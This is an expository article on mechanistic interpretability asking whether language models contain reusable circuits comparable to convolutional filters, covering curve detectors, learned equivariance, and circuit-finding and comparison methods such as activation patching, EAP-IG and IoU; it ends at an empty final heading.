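# Modular circuits for language inside large transformer models

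## What a counterpart of convolution would be in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Nearly all such models have the same basic design, the transformer. They acquire their abilities in training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights without anyone deciding what a given weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the trained weights compute. They typically choose a narrow task, find the parts of the model that perform it and describe the mechanism. It is much less clear whether these mechanisms have parts in common. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) ask to what extent language models implement reusable functions in subnetworks that combine to perform more complex tasks.

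Image-recognition networks contain a well-understood reusable part, the convolutional filter, and it gives the question about language models a definite shape.

### Convolution

A fully connected layer that turns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into another 32 by 32 grid of numbers, such as a map of where edges occur, has 1,048,576 weights, one for each pairing of its 1,024 inputs with its 1,024 outputs. The layer also has no built-in information about which pixels are next to each other. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that if the pixels of every training image were scrambled in the same way, a fully connected network retrained on them would reach exactly the same accuracy, even though the images would look like static to a person.

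Convolution replaces all this with one small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, which slides across the image. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, from the same textbook, explains the idea with the children's game "Where's Waldo". What Waldo looks like does not depend on where he stands, so a single Waldo detector can score every patch of the scene by the same rule. For a 3 by 3 filter K and an image X, the output at row i and column j is

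H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b), with a and b each running from −1 to 1,

where u is a constant. The formula contains two restrictions. Each output depends only on its immediate neighbourhood (local connections), and K is the same for every i and j (shared weights). Either restriction alone already shrinks the layer a great deal:

| 32 by 32 map to 32 by 32 map | Weights |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 |
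| Local connections only, each output with its own weights | 8,836 |
| Shared weights only, each output still connected to the whole image | 3,969 |
| Local connections and shared weights | 9 |

Weight sharing also follows from translation equivariance, the requirement that shifting the image shifts the output map by the same amount. If the input is a black image with one bright pixel, the outputs show the weights attached to that pixel. When the pixel moves, the outputs must move with it, so the weights at the new location must equal those at the old one. This holds for any linear layer, ignoring the borders of the image.

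Chris Olah (2014), in *Conv Nets*, compared convolution's weight sharing to a function that a programmer writes once and calls from many places. Hubel and Wiesel had earlier found neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to edges in small patches of the visual field. Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 repeated similar local detectors across an image, and LeCun and collaborators trained such networks to read handwritten ZIP codes in 1989. The designers of these networks fixed the sharing in advance. In a language model, a counterpart would have to emerge during training, as filters resembling convolution can in image networks that start without them.

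### The transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer design for translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. The later GPT-3 has 96 layers.

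Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that carries information from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back. Because these results accumulate, what a component writes in layer 2 is still available in layer 20 unless something in between deletes it. The parts of a mechanism can therefore be in layers that are far apart.

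A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares a vector computed from the current token (the query) with one computed from each token it may draw on (the keys), converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes a third set of vectors (the values) in those proportions. Which tokens a head draws on and what it copies from them are thus separate matters, settled by separate weights. The MLP block, also called the feed-forward network, handles each token's vector on its own. In the original design it computes

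FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

which expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. The two matrices W₁ and W₂ hold about 2.1 million weights. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### Circuits, motifs and modules

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Researchers on language models often use bigger nodes, such as whole attention heads, and define a circuit as a small subgraph of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a particular task. One much-studied circuit completes sentences that mention two people and then have one of them give something to the other. If Matthew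 and Robert are mentioned and Robert then gives a ring to someone, the right continuation is "Matthew". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes how this works in GPT-2. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, others write a signal that steers attention away from that name, and a last group copies the name that remains.

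A motif is a wiring pattern that recurs in many circuits, whatever content passes through it. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word from systems biology. One of their examples is "unioning over cases," in which an image network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then joins the two in units that respond to either. They suggest that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, since understanding a motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand.

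"Module" has several meanings in this literature. *Conv Nets* defines it as a group of neurons that appears in multiple places, which makes every convolutional filter a module. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines it by function, as a subset of weights responsible for a particular job. A comparison with convolution needs a stricter definition, in which a module is a part with one function that an engineer could remove, keep or move with little effect on the rest. Many circuits would fail that definition because their heads also do other work, so deleting them damages unrelated abilities. Two circuits can also share a motif without sharing any weights.

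### What could be reused

Every transformer already shares weights across positions, so that cannot be the counterpart of convolution. An MLP block applies the same 2.1 million weights to the fifth token and the five-hundredth, and an attention head uses the same matrices to compute queries, keys and values at every token. Vaswani and colleagues describe the MLP block as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the same definition, so the point still holds for the standard design.

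Locality, the other half of convolution, suits language less well than it suits images. A verb may be far from its subject, and a narrow filter can connect the two only through many layers, whereas attention links any two tokens in one step. This was part of the argument for using transformers instead of the earlier convolutional language networks.

The architecture does not determine whether the model applies one computation to different content, in different tasks or languages. Each layer also has its own weights, so a model that needs the same operation in early and late layers must learn it twice. The two copies could follow a common pattern but would not share weights.

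Some recent findings look like this kind of reuse. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies a small group of components that tracks how much of a target length remains. The same group is active when a model predicts the end of a tweet quoted inside a news article and when it formats a table made of text characters. The paper also cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which one base-10 addition circuit handles plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

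Training does not automatically produce such sharing, however. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The operation and the range of numbers were the same for both pairs, so one adder would have sufficed, but the networks learned addition twice. To test for this, the researchers froze the trained weights and searched for the smallest set that could still compute a + b, by learning a mask that keeps or drops each weight, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. Then they deleted that set. In a feed-forward network, accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy after the deletion was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

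The paper's explanation is that an ordinary network must learn to route data and to transform it with the same weights, and that routing two different inputs to one adder is hard. In transformers trained on SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, the same researchers found weights that served only certain combinations of commands, although the same rules governed the others. This happened even though transformers have attention heads dedicated to routing, which might have been expected to help.

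### Four tests

A convolutional filter has four properties that make it a reusable part, and each of them gives a test for candidates in language models.

Recurrence means that the same structure appears repeatedly. In a convolutional network this is true by construction, because the same filter is applied at all 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 map. In a language model, the evidence for recurrence would be finding the same components in the circuits for several tasks, or the same wiring in several layers or in separately trained models.

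A part is general if its function is useful for many inputs. A filter for vertical edges detects only one pattern, but it detects that pattern in a door frame as well as in a tree trunk. A large component may appear in the circuits for many tasks because it does many different things, so recurrence alone does not establish generality. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC. Only circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks.

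Separability means that a part can be removed or kept on its own. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces its own output map. A layer with 64 filters of size 3 by 3 on a colour image has 1,792 parameters, 28 for each filter. Setting one filter's 28 parameters to zero makes its map zero everywhere and leaves the other 63 maps unchanged. Attention heads are similar, since each adds its output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer. A head is therefore easy to delete, but only experiments can show whether deleting it removes one function and leaves the others intact.

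Finally, a portable part must work in another model. The size of a filter does not depend on the size of the image, so the same nine numbers can be applied to a thumbnail or to a photograph of a million pixels. The next layer of the receiving network must still be able to use the map that the filter produces, however, and this problem is worse in transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models can therefore perform the same computation while storing the intermediate results in different directions, and a head copied from one to the other would then read the wrong information. Moving a part between language models probably requires some translation between their residual streams, which a filter applied to raw pixels never needs.

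### Why the answer matters

Explaining a model one task at a time takes a lot of work. The most direct way to find a circuit is to intervene on each candidate connection and observe the effect, so the computation required rises with the number of components. Faster approximations exist, but *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a field whose methods still return one circuit per task or one diagram per prompt. A person or another language model must then interpret the parts. If a thousand tasks each had a circuit of thirty parts and no two circuits overlapped, there would be thirty thousand parts to interpret. If the circuits instead drew on two hundred shared parts, only those would need interpreting, though they would also have to be recognised in new circuits. Merullo and colleagues point out that if a model handles every task in its own way,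 a circuit for each task leaves researchers no better off than having the full model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still treats the step from isolated case studies to general explanations as unfinished.

In *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), He, Zheng and colleagues tried to compile such a stock, which they call a modular circuit vocabulary, and set five criteria for it. Reusability is the share of tasks whose circuits contain the part, so it measures recurrence. Consistency is the largest share of tasks in which the part receives the same interpretation, which is close to generality. Locality favours parts whose components lie near each other in the model and behave alike. This is related to separability but doesn't test it by removing the part. The other two criteria apply to the vocabulary as a whole. Composability means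 that connected parts should combine logically, and globality means that the total number of parts should stay small. None of the five corresponds to portability between models.

On an 8-billion-parameter medical language model and four medical tasks, the parts the method found scored 0.32 to 0.37 for reusability, where 1 means a part appears in every task's circuit. Simpler ways of grouping components, including random selection, reached at most 0.21. Consistency, which measures how stable a part's interpretation is across tasks, was 0.26 to 0.40, about the same as for the simpler groupings, including random selection.

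## Repeated structure in trained vision networks

Every convolutional network contains repeated parts by design, since each filter operates at every position in the image. The design does not include copies of a feature at other angles, sizes or colours, so any that exist come from training. Any reusable circuit in a language model would also have to come from training.

### Families of transformed features

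InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found that many of its neurons fall into groups that detect transformed versions of the same basic feature. A neuron here means one filter and the map it produces. Early layers contain edge, line and curve detectors at many angles. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones later. Some colour detectors differ only in hue. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirror-image pairs more common, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right. This fits the photographs, in which small curves occur at every angle but dogs are seldom upside down.

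Some of these families were unexpected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, for example, describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, each in its own orientation.

The translation equivariance of convolution is one case of a general property. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g · x) = g · f(x).

Suppose x is an image patch and f(x) lists the activations of ten curve detectors. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the patch, and on the right it moves each activation along the list to the detector for the new angle. Rotating the input therefore only reorders the output.

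The weights between layers have the same symmetry. If a is a feature in one layer, b is a feature in the next, and T turns both by the same angle, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)).

When T is a shift, this equation holds exactly in a convolutional layer because the designers built it in. For rotations in InceptionV1, it holds approximately, and only training could have caused this. Olah and colleagues therefore count equivariance as a motif.

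### The curve circuit

The best-studied family consists of ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called 3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated photographs that activate one of these neurons. The neuron gradually stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also drew artificial curves, some of which produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average. They labelled more than 800 image patches by hand for one neuron and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its expected activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

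The network builds curve detectors over several layers. Its third convolutional layer has small curve detectors that respond most strongly to several concentric curves at once. The next layer, 3a, has more general curve detectors, but each also responds weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. The curve detectors in 3b no longer have this unwanted response.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the 5 by 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector in layer 3a to a later one in layer 3b. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the path of the curve, so the later neuron activates when short pieces of curve at the right angle appear all along that path. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so their activity inhibits the later neuron. For the next neuron in the family, the path of positive weights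 is rotated by the difference in angle, and different early detectors excite it.

Later neurons combine curves of all orientations into circle detectors, which respond the same way however the image is rotated. The same wiring pattern combines small curves into small circles in an early layer and large curves into large circles in a later one.

To test their account, the researchers built the circuit themselves. Olah describes the replica in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights set by a small Python program. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the replica with the original on artificial curves in *Curve Circuits* and found that the hand-built neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a description of the weights, because a serious misunderstanding of the circuit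 would probably have produced neurons that behave differently.

The ten curve-detecting neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found additional curve detectors in the gaps using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the gaps therefore came from examining neurons individually, when the network had spread certain features over several neurons.

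Curve detectors do well on recurrence and generality, two of the four tests. They appear at many angles, and detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all use them. Olah and colleagues also found them in three other networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they call this evidence anecdotal. It does not show whether the detectors are portable, because each network learned its own and nobody moved one between networks. The ten copies in InceptionV1 do not share weights, so the network had to learn the same circuit ten times. Olah and colleagues compare this to a computer program that repeats the text of one function many times.

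### Whether training discovers convolution

InceptionV1 had its shift symmetry from the start. A fully connected network could acquire it, since it can represent any convolution by setting distant weights to zero and repeating the remaining ones at every position, but it rarely learns to do so in ordinary training. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network, converted it at various stages into a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function, and then continued training with all the extra weights free to change.

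The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and a fully connected network trained in the usual way reached between 55% and 58%. A convolutional network converted to a fully connected one before any training reached 62.5%, so the convolutional starting arrangement helped on its own. Networks converted after about 20 passes through the data ended up slightly better than the convolutional network. None of the converted networks moved far from convolution. Weights outside the original neighbourhoods made up at most 8% of the overall size (the norm) of the weights, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. This means that there are good solutions close to convolution, and training that starts near them stays near them, but training from a random starting point ends up elsewhere.

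A different training rule can get closer. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, first measured how much each half of convolution contributes, in a network with one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones:

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 87.05% |
| Local connections, no shared weights | Ordinary | 85.86% |
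| Fully connected | Ordinary | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |

Local connections account for about seven points of the eight-point gap between the fully connected and the convolutional network, and weight sharing for about one. Neyshabur's rule, β-LASSO, is therefore designed only to reduce the number of connections. At each step it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, then deletes any weight below a threshold. The rule doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, yet the surviving weights in each filter clustered in a small area of the image. Ordinary training of the same network produced dense filters, with similar values at nearby pixels.

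The rule does nothing to make filters at different positions alike, and Neyshabur left weight sharing for later work. His theoretical analysis indicates why it is harder. He derives a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, and this limit grows with

k·b + |d(g)|,

where k is the number of distinct weight values, b is the number of bits that store each value, and |d(g)| is the length of a description of which connections use which value. Sharing reduces k. But if the pattern of sharing is irregular, describing it can cost as much as sharing saves. Convolution avoids this cost because its pattern fits in one sentence.

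In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) obtained both local filters and repetition by controlling the data, without a special rule. They generated two classes of 28 by 28 pixel images, one of which varies more rapidly across the image than the other. Each image began as Gaussian noise with the same statistics at every position, and a function that flattens extreme values then gave it sharp edges. A fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy.

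About half of the neurons developed local filters. To measure this, the researchers used the inverse participation ratio of a neuron's weights,

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²,

which is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 pixels have equal weight. It rose during training for the local neurons. In further experiments the local filters spread out to cover the input, had similar shapes once centred, and resembled the filters that a convolutional network learned on the same task.

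The control experiment used plain Gaussian images with the same average and pairwise pixel correlations. These images were just as symmetric under shifts but looked blurry. The network classified them almost as well, but its weights formed waves across the whole image instead of local filters. Shift symmetry was therefore not enough to produce local filters, and the images also needed structure that pairwise correlations do not capture, such as sharp edges.

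One of the experiments used 40 million of these synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. That difference may partly explain why the fully connected networks of d'Ascoli and colleagues developed nothing similar.

### Symmetry in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. Their attention heads can connect any patch to any other, so they must learn from data most of the shift symmetry that convolution provides. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the equivariance of 410 trained image classifiers by how much their outputs change under very small shifts, rotations and shears. Transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. Model size, the amount of data and the training method affected equivariance more than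 did a design change meant to improve it. Convolutional networks were less equivariant than commonly assumed, because reducing the resolution between layers and applying nonlinear functions both distort fine detail.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found a flaw in this measure. Of four networks, it gave the worst score to one with exact rotation symmetry and the best to an untrained one. The main problem is that it assumes in advance how internal features should change when the input rotates. This undermines layer-by-layer measurements more than the comparison of whole classifiers, whose predictions should stay the same. Gruver and colleagues also got similar results for whole classifiers with two other measures. Schlesinger and colleagues instead propose checking whether inputs with similar internal features still have similar features after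 the transformation. By this measure, training on rotated copies increased equivariance in the last layer on most tasks but not on colourising photographs, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

The symmetry that networks learn from data is only approximate. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested an image model that scans patches in sequence instead of using attention. Even after training on images rotated by any angle, the model's accuracy varied between 85.0% and 86.5% over four right-angle rotations, while a version with built-in rotation symmetry stayed at about 88.5%. Gruver and colleagues found that equivariance weakens on images unlike the training data, in convolutional networks as much as in transformers. In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026), built-in symmetry clearly helped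 models trained on a tenth of the data but made practically no difference to those trained on all of it.

None of these measurements shows that a transformer contains repeated parts. A model can respond consistently to rotated inputs without having any rotated copies inside, and Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, found a mechanism of this kind. They trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. An attention head compares points i and j with the score

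xᵢᵀ B xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the coordinates of the points and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating the whole shape changes neither. In the trained models the attention patterns stayed nearly constant under rotation, as this mechanism would predict. So one head can handle every rotation, where InceptionV1 has ten separate curve detectors.

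### What symmetry language has

In each of these cases, the learned structure matches a symmetry of the data. For curves, which occur at all angles, the network learns rotated detectors, and for dogs, which face left or right, it learns mirrored ones. If language models develop reusable circuits for the same reason, text must also have a symmetry. Shifting an image is an unusually good symmetry because it applies to nearly any picture, another shift undoes it, and its effect on the correct output is known in advance. Language has three obvious candidates, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

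In language, the closest equivalent to shifting an image is moving a phrase. "The old dog" has the same internal structure in "The old dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the old dog", so the same analysis of the phrase could work in both places. But the move reverses who chased whom, and with pronouns it also changes the words ("she saw him" becomes "he saw her"). Moving the phrase to most other positions makes the sentence ungrammatical. The symmetry is nearly exact only when the entire text shifts, for instance because an unrelated sentence comes before it. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which already provides much of what that case needs.

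Nesting is more like a change of scale. "The dog barked" can go inside "Mary said that the dog barked", and that sentence can go inside "Tom doubts that Mary said that the dog barked". A circuit that finds the subject of a verb would be useful at every level. Nesting can't always be reversed, because "The dog barked" has no outer clause to remove. This may not matter much, since Olah and colleagues also found families in InceptionV1 whose transformations are less strictly structured than rotations. Nesting can also change the grammar, which is a more serious problem. "What did he buy?" becomes "I know what he bought", with a different word order and verb form. Depth is limited too, since most readers lose track of "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and a transformer has a fixed number of layers to process such a sentence.

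Replacing words comes nearest to satisfying the definition. Let s be the operation that swaps two names, such as Matthew and Robert, wherever they occur. A language model with this symmetry would satisfy

P(s(y) | s(x)) = P(y | x),

where x is the text so far and y is the next token. This is the equivariance equation again, written for probabilities, and applying s a second time undoes it. In the sentence about the ring, the swap changes the correct answer from "Matthew" to "Robert", exactly as the equation requires.

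The symmetry soon breaks down for other words. "Dog" and "dogs" need different verbs, "coffee" is a likely object of "drink" but "theorems" is not, and "kicked the bucket" loses its idiomatic meaning if "bucket" is replaced with "pail". Even names are not fully interchangeable, since "Elizabeth" is much more likely than "Robert" after "Queen". A language model has to learn these differences, so training works against an exact symmetry. Training an image classifier usually does not, because moving a cat to the left in an image doesn't change the correct label.

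The candidates also suggest different kinds of reuse. A vocabulary is too large for each word to have its own circuit, so substitution favours one mechanism that works for any word, just as the attention head above works at any angle. Nesting could instead lead to similar circuits in several layers, like the circle detectors of different sizes. A search that counts recurring wiring patterns could find these copies, but it might miss a single mechanism used for every name.

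## How a circuit is found and how two circuits are compared

Any test for reuse needs at least two circuits and a way to compare them. Most methods for finding a circuit start from a pair of inputs that differ in one respect. One example is subject-verb agreement, which Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) use in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* The clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", needs a plural verb such as "are", while the corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", needs a singular verb such as "is". Only the number of the subject differs, so any part of the model that makes it continue the two inputs differently must carry that information.

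The task also needs a metric, a single number for how well the model performs. Here it is

m = P(plural verbs) − P(singular verbs),

where P is the probability that the model gives to such verbs as the next word. A capable model has a positive m on the clean input and a negative one on the corrupted input. A graded metric also registers small effects, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss.

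The researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output. The residual stream gives each node an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model, has 32,491 edges, and the researchers look for the few that matter for agreement.

### Activation patching

The most direct method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The key on the cabinet" and stores the output of every component. The researcher then runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but replaces the value carried by one edge with the stored value from the first sentence. Suppose the edge leads from a head that copies information from the subject to the last word, and m falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The edge then has an effect of −0.5 and probably belongs in the circuit. If m stays at 0.6, the researcher can leave the edge out of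 the circuit.

Patching also works in the other direction, by restoring one clean value in a run on the corrupted sentence. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the subject's grammatical number, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings back the plural verb. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either hurts the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't help.

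A method called ACDC automates the search by going through the edges from the output back towards the input. It patches each edge in turn and permanently discards it if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. In GPT-2 small, it reduced one task's circuit to 68 edges, but it requires a separate run for every edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

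### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the estimate is

effect(u → v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥm.

Here zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean sentence and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇ᵥm is the rate at which the metric changes as each coordinate of the receiver's input increases. If corruption changes the sender's output by (2, −1) and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.7. Two forward passes give every zᵤ and z′ᵤ, and one backward pass gives every gradient, regardless of how many edges the model has.

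The estimate assumes, often wrongly, that the metric keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean input. Suppose the metric m depends on a single activation z and equals z up to a maximum of 1. If z is 3 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, patching would lower m from 1 to 0. But the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so EAP gives this edge a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients, in a version called EAP-IG. They blend the input vectors of the two sentences in several proportions, compute the gradient for each blend and use the average:

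effect(u → v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/K) Σ ∇ᵥm(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to K,

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted inputs. If z rises evenly from 0 to 3 along this path, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still short of the true −1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. More steps would bring the estimate closer, though in practice the researchers found five sufficient.

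EAP-IG did much better than EAP on agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP produced useless circuits until they had about a thousand edges. It selected many heads with no incoming edges, and when the researchers removed these heads from circuits of 100 or 200 edges, nothing was left. EAP-IG gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, without which the circuit cannot work. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with those from real patching on every task, and EAP's correlated less well. EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, so its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges correctly. On the task with two names and a gift, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance when the methods used the task's own metric, while circuits from real patching exceeded 0.8.

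All these methods depend on a well-chosen corrupted input. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by optimising the whole circuit at once, and reports smaller and more faithful circuits on two standard tasks.

A different approach replaces heads and MLP blocks with smaller, more specialised parts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train an auxiliary network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that reproduces the outputs of the MLP blocks from features. For one prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt so that these influences simply add up. A graph for "The keys on the cabinet" could therefore show plural information travelling from "keys" to the last word, but not why the head attended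 to "keys" rather than "cabinet", which is much of the difficulty of agreement. In an 18-layer model, the best substitute network also predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, so the researchers check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model.

### Zero, mean and patching ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a dataset, and patching inserts its output on another input, such as the corrupted sentence.

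Zero ablation is the simplest method, but it can mislead. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector to the residual stream in every sentence, and later components have adapted to it. The head carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but setting its output to zero gives the later components inputs unlike any from training, so performance on subject-verb agreement may collapse along with everything else. The drop then looks like evidence that the head handles agreement. The risk is greatest for outlier units, some of which have values twenty times as large as others in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to studies that pick out "language" units by contrasting sentences with lists of non-words and then set those units to zero.

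Mean ablation would leave the constant vector in place. But when a component's outputs lie on a curve, their mean can be a value the component never produces. If the outputs are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre. Patching inserts a value that the component really produces, but it reveals only what differs between the two inputs. A head that recognises "cabinet" as a noun would do so in both sentences and get a score near zero, even if the model could not choose a verb without it.

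### Faithfulness

Individual scores don't guarantee that the selected edges work together. To test a whole circuit, researchers run the model on the clean sentence and give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted sentence. The input to a component v is then

Σ zᵤ (edges in the circuit) + Σ z′ᵤ (all other edges).

Usually well over 90% of the edges now carry information about "key", so the model should predict "is" unless the circuit contains what it needs to predict "are". Faithfulness places the result on a scale between the fully corrupted model and the intact one:

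F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted).

Many studies compute the metric from logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits can lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's is 4 in the full model, −2 in the corrupted model, and 3.4 when only the circuit is intact. Then F = (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.9, so the circuit accounts for 90% of the performance.

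A common procedure is to add edges in order of importance until F reaches 0.85. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for agreement contained only 0.71% of the edges on average. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because it may omit components that work against the correct answer. Such a circuit may score above 1. The researchers therefore rank edges by the absolute size of their effect, which keeps harmful edges as well as helpful ones.

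### Comparing two circuits

Suppose the agreement circuit has 40 edges, the circuit for another task has 60, and they share 20. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared edges by the number of edges that occur in either circuit. There are 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 of these, so the IoU is 20/80 = 0.25. Recall is the fraction of one circuit's edges that the other contains. The agreement circuit contains 20 of the other circuit's 60 edges, a recall of 0.33, while the other circuit contains 20 of the agreement circuit's 40, a recall of 0.5. A difference in size lowers the IoU even when one circuit contains the other. If all 40 agreement edges were among the other circuit's 60, the IoU would be 40/60 = 0.67.

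Whether an IoU of 0.25 is high depends on whether researchers count nodes or edges. In GPT-2 small, the 2024 study by Hanna and colleagues found a node IoU of at least about 0.25 for every pair of tasks, but edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Comparison with chance doesn't help much, because almost any real overlap is statistically significant. Random sets of 40 and 60 edges from that model would share 0.07 edges on average.

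Cross-task faithfulness compares circuits more directly by measuring how much performance remains when one task's circuit runs on the other task's inputs. The same study compared a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") with one about capitals ("Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania"). The circuits had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, a difference that a symmetric measure of overlap such as IoU cannot show.

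Size is part of the explanation. The category circuit is much larger than the others, and it is moderately faithful on agreement too. Which edges two circuits share also matters, but IoU counts every edge equally, whether it is the indispensable one from the input to the first MLP block or one that adds a hundredth to the score. Node overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 across all pairs of tasks, but this mainly reflects pairs whose circuits share almost everything or almost nothing. Cross-task faithfulness, like ordinary faithfulness, can also be misleadingly high because the circuit leaves out components that would have hurt performance.

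### Whether a task has only one circuit

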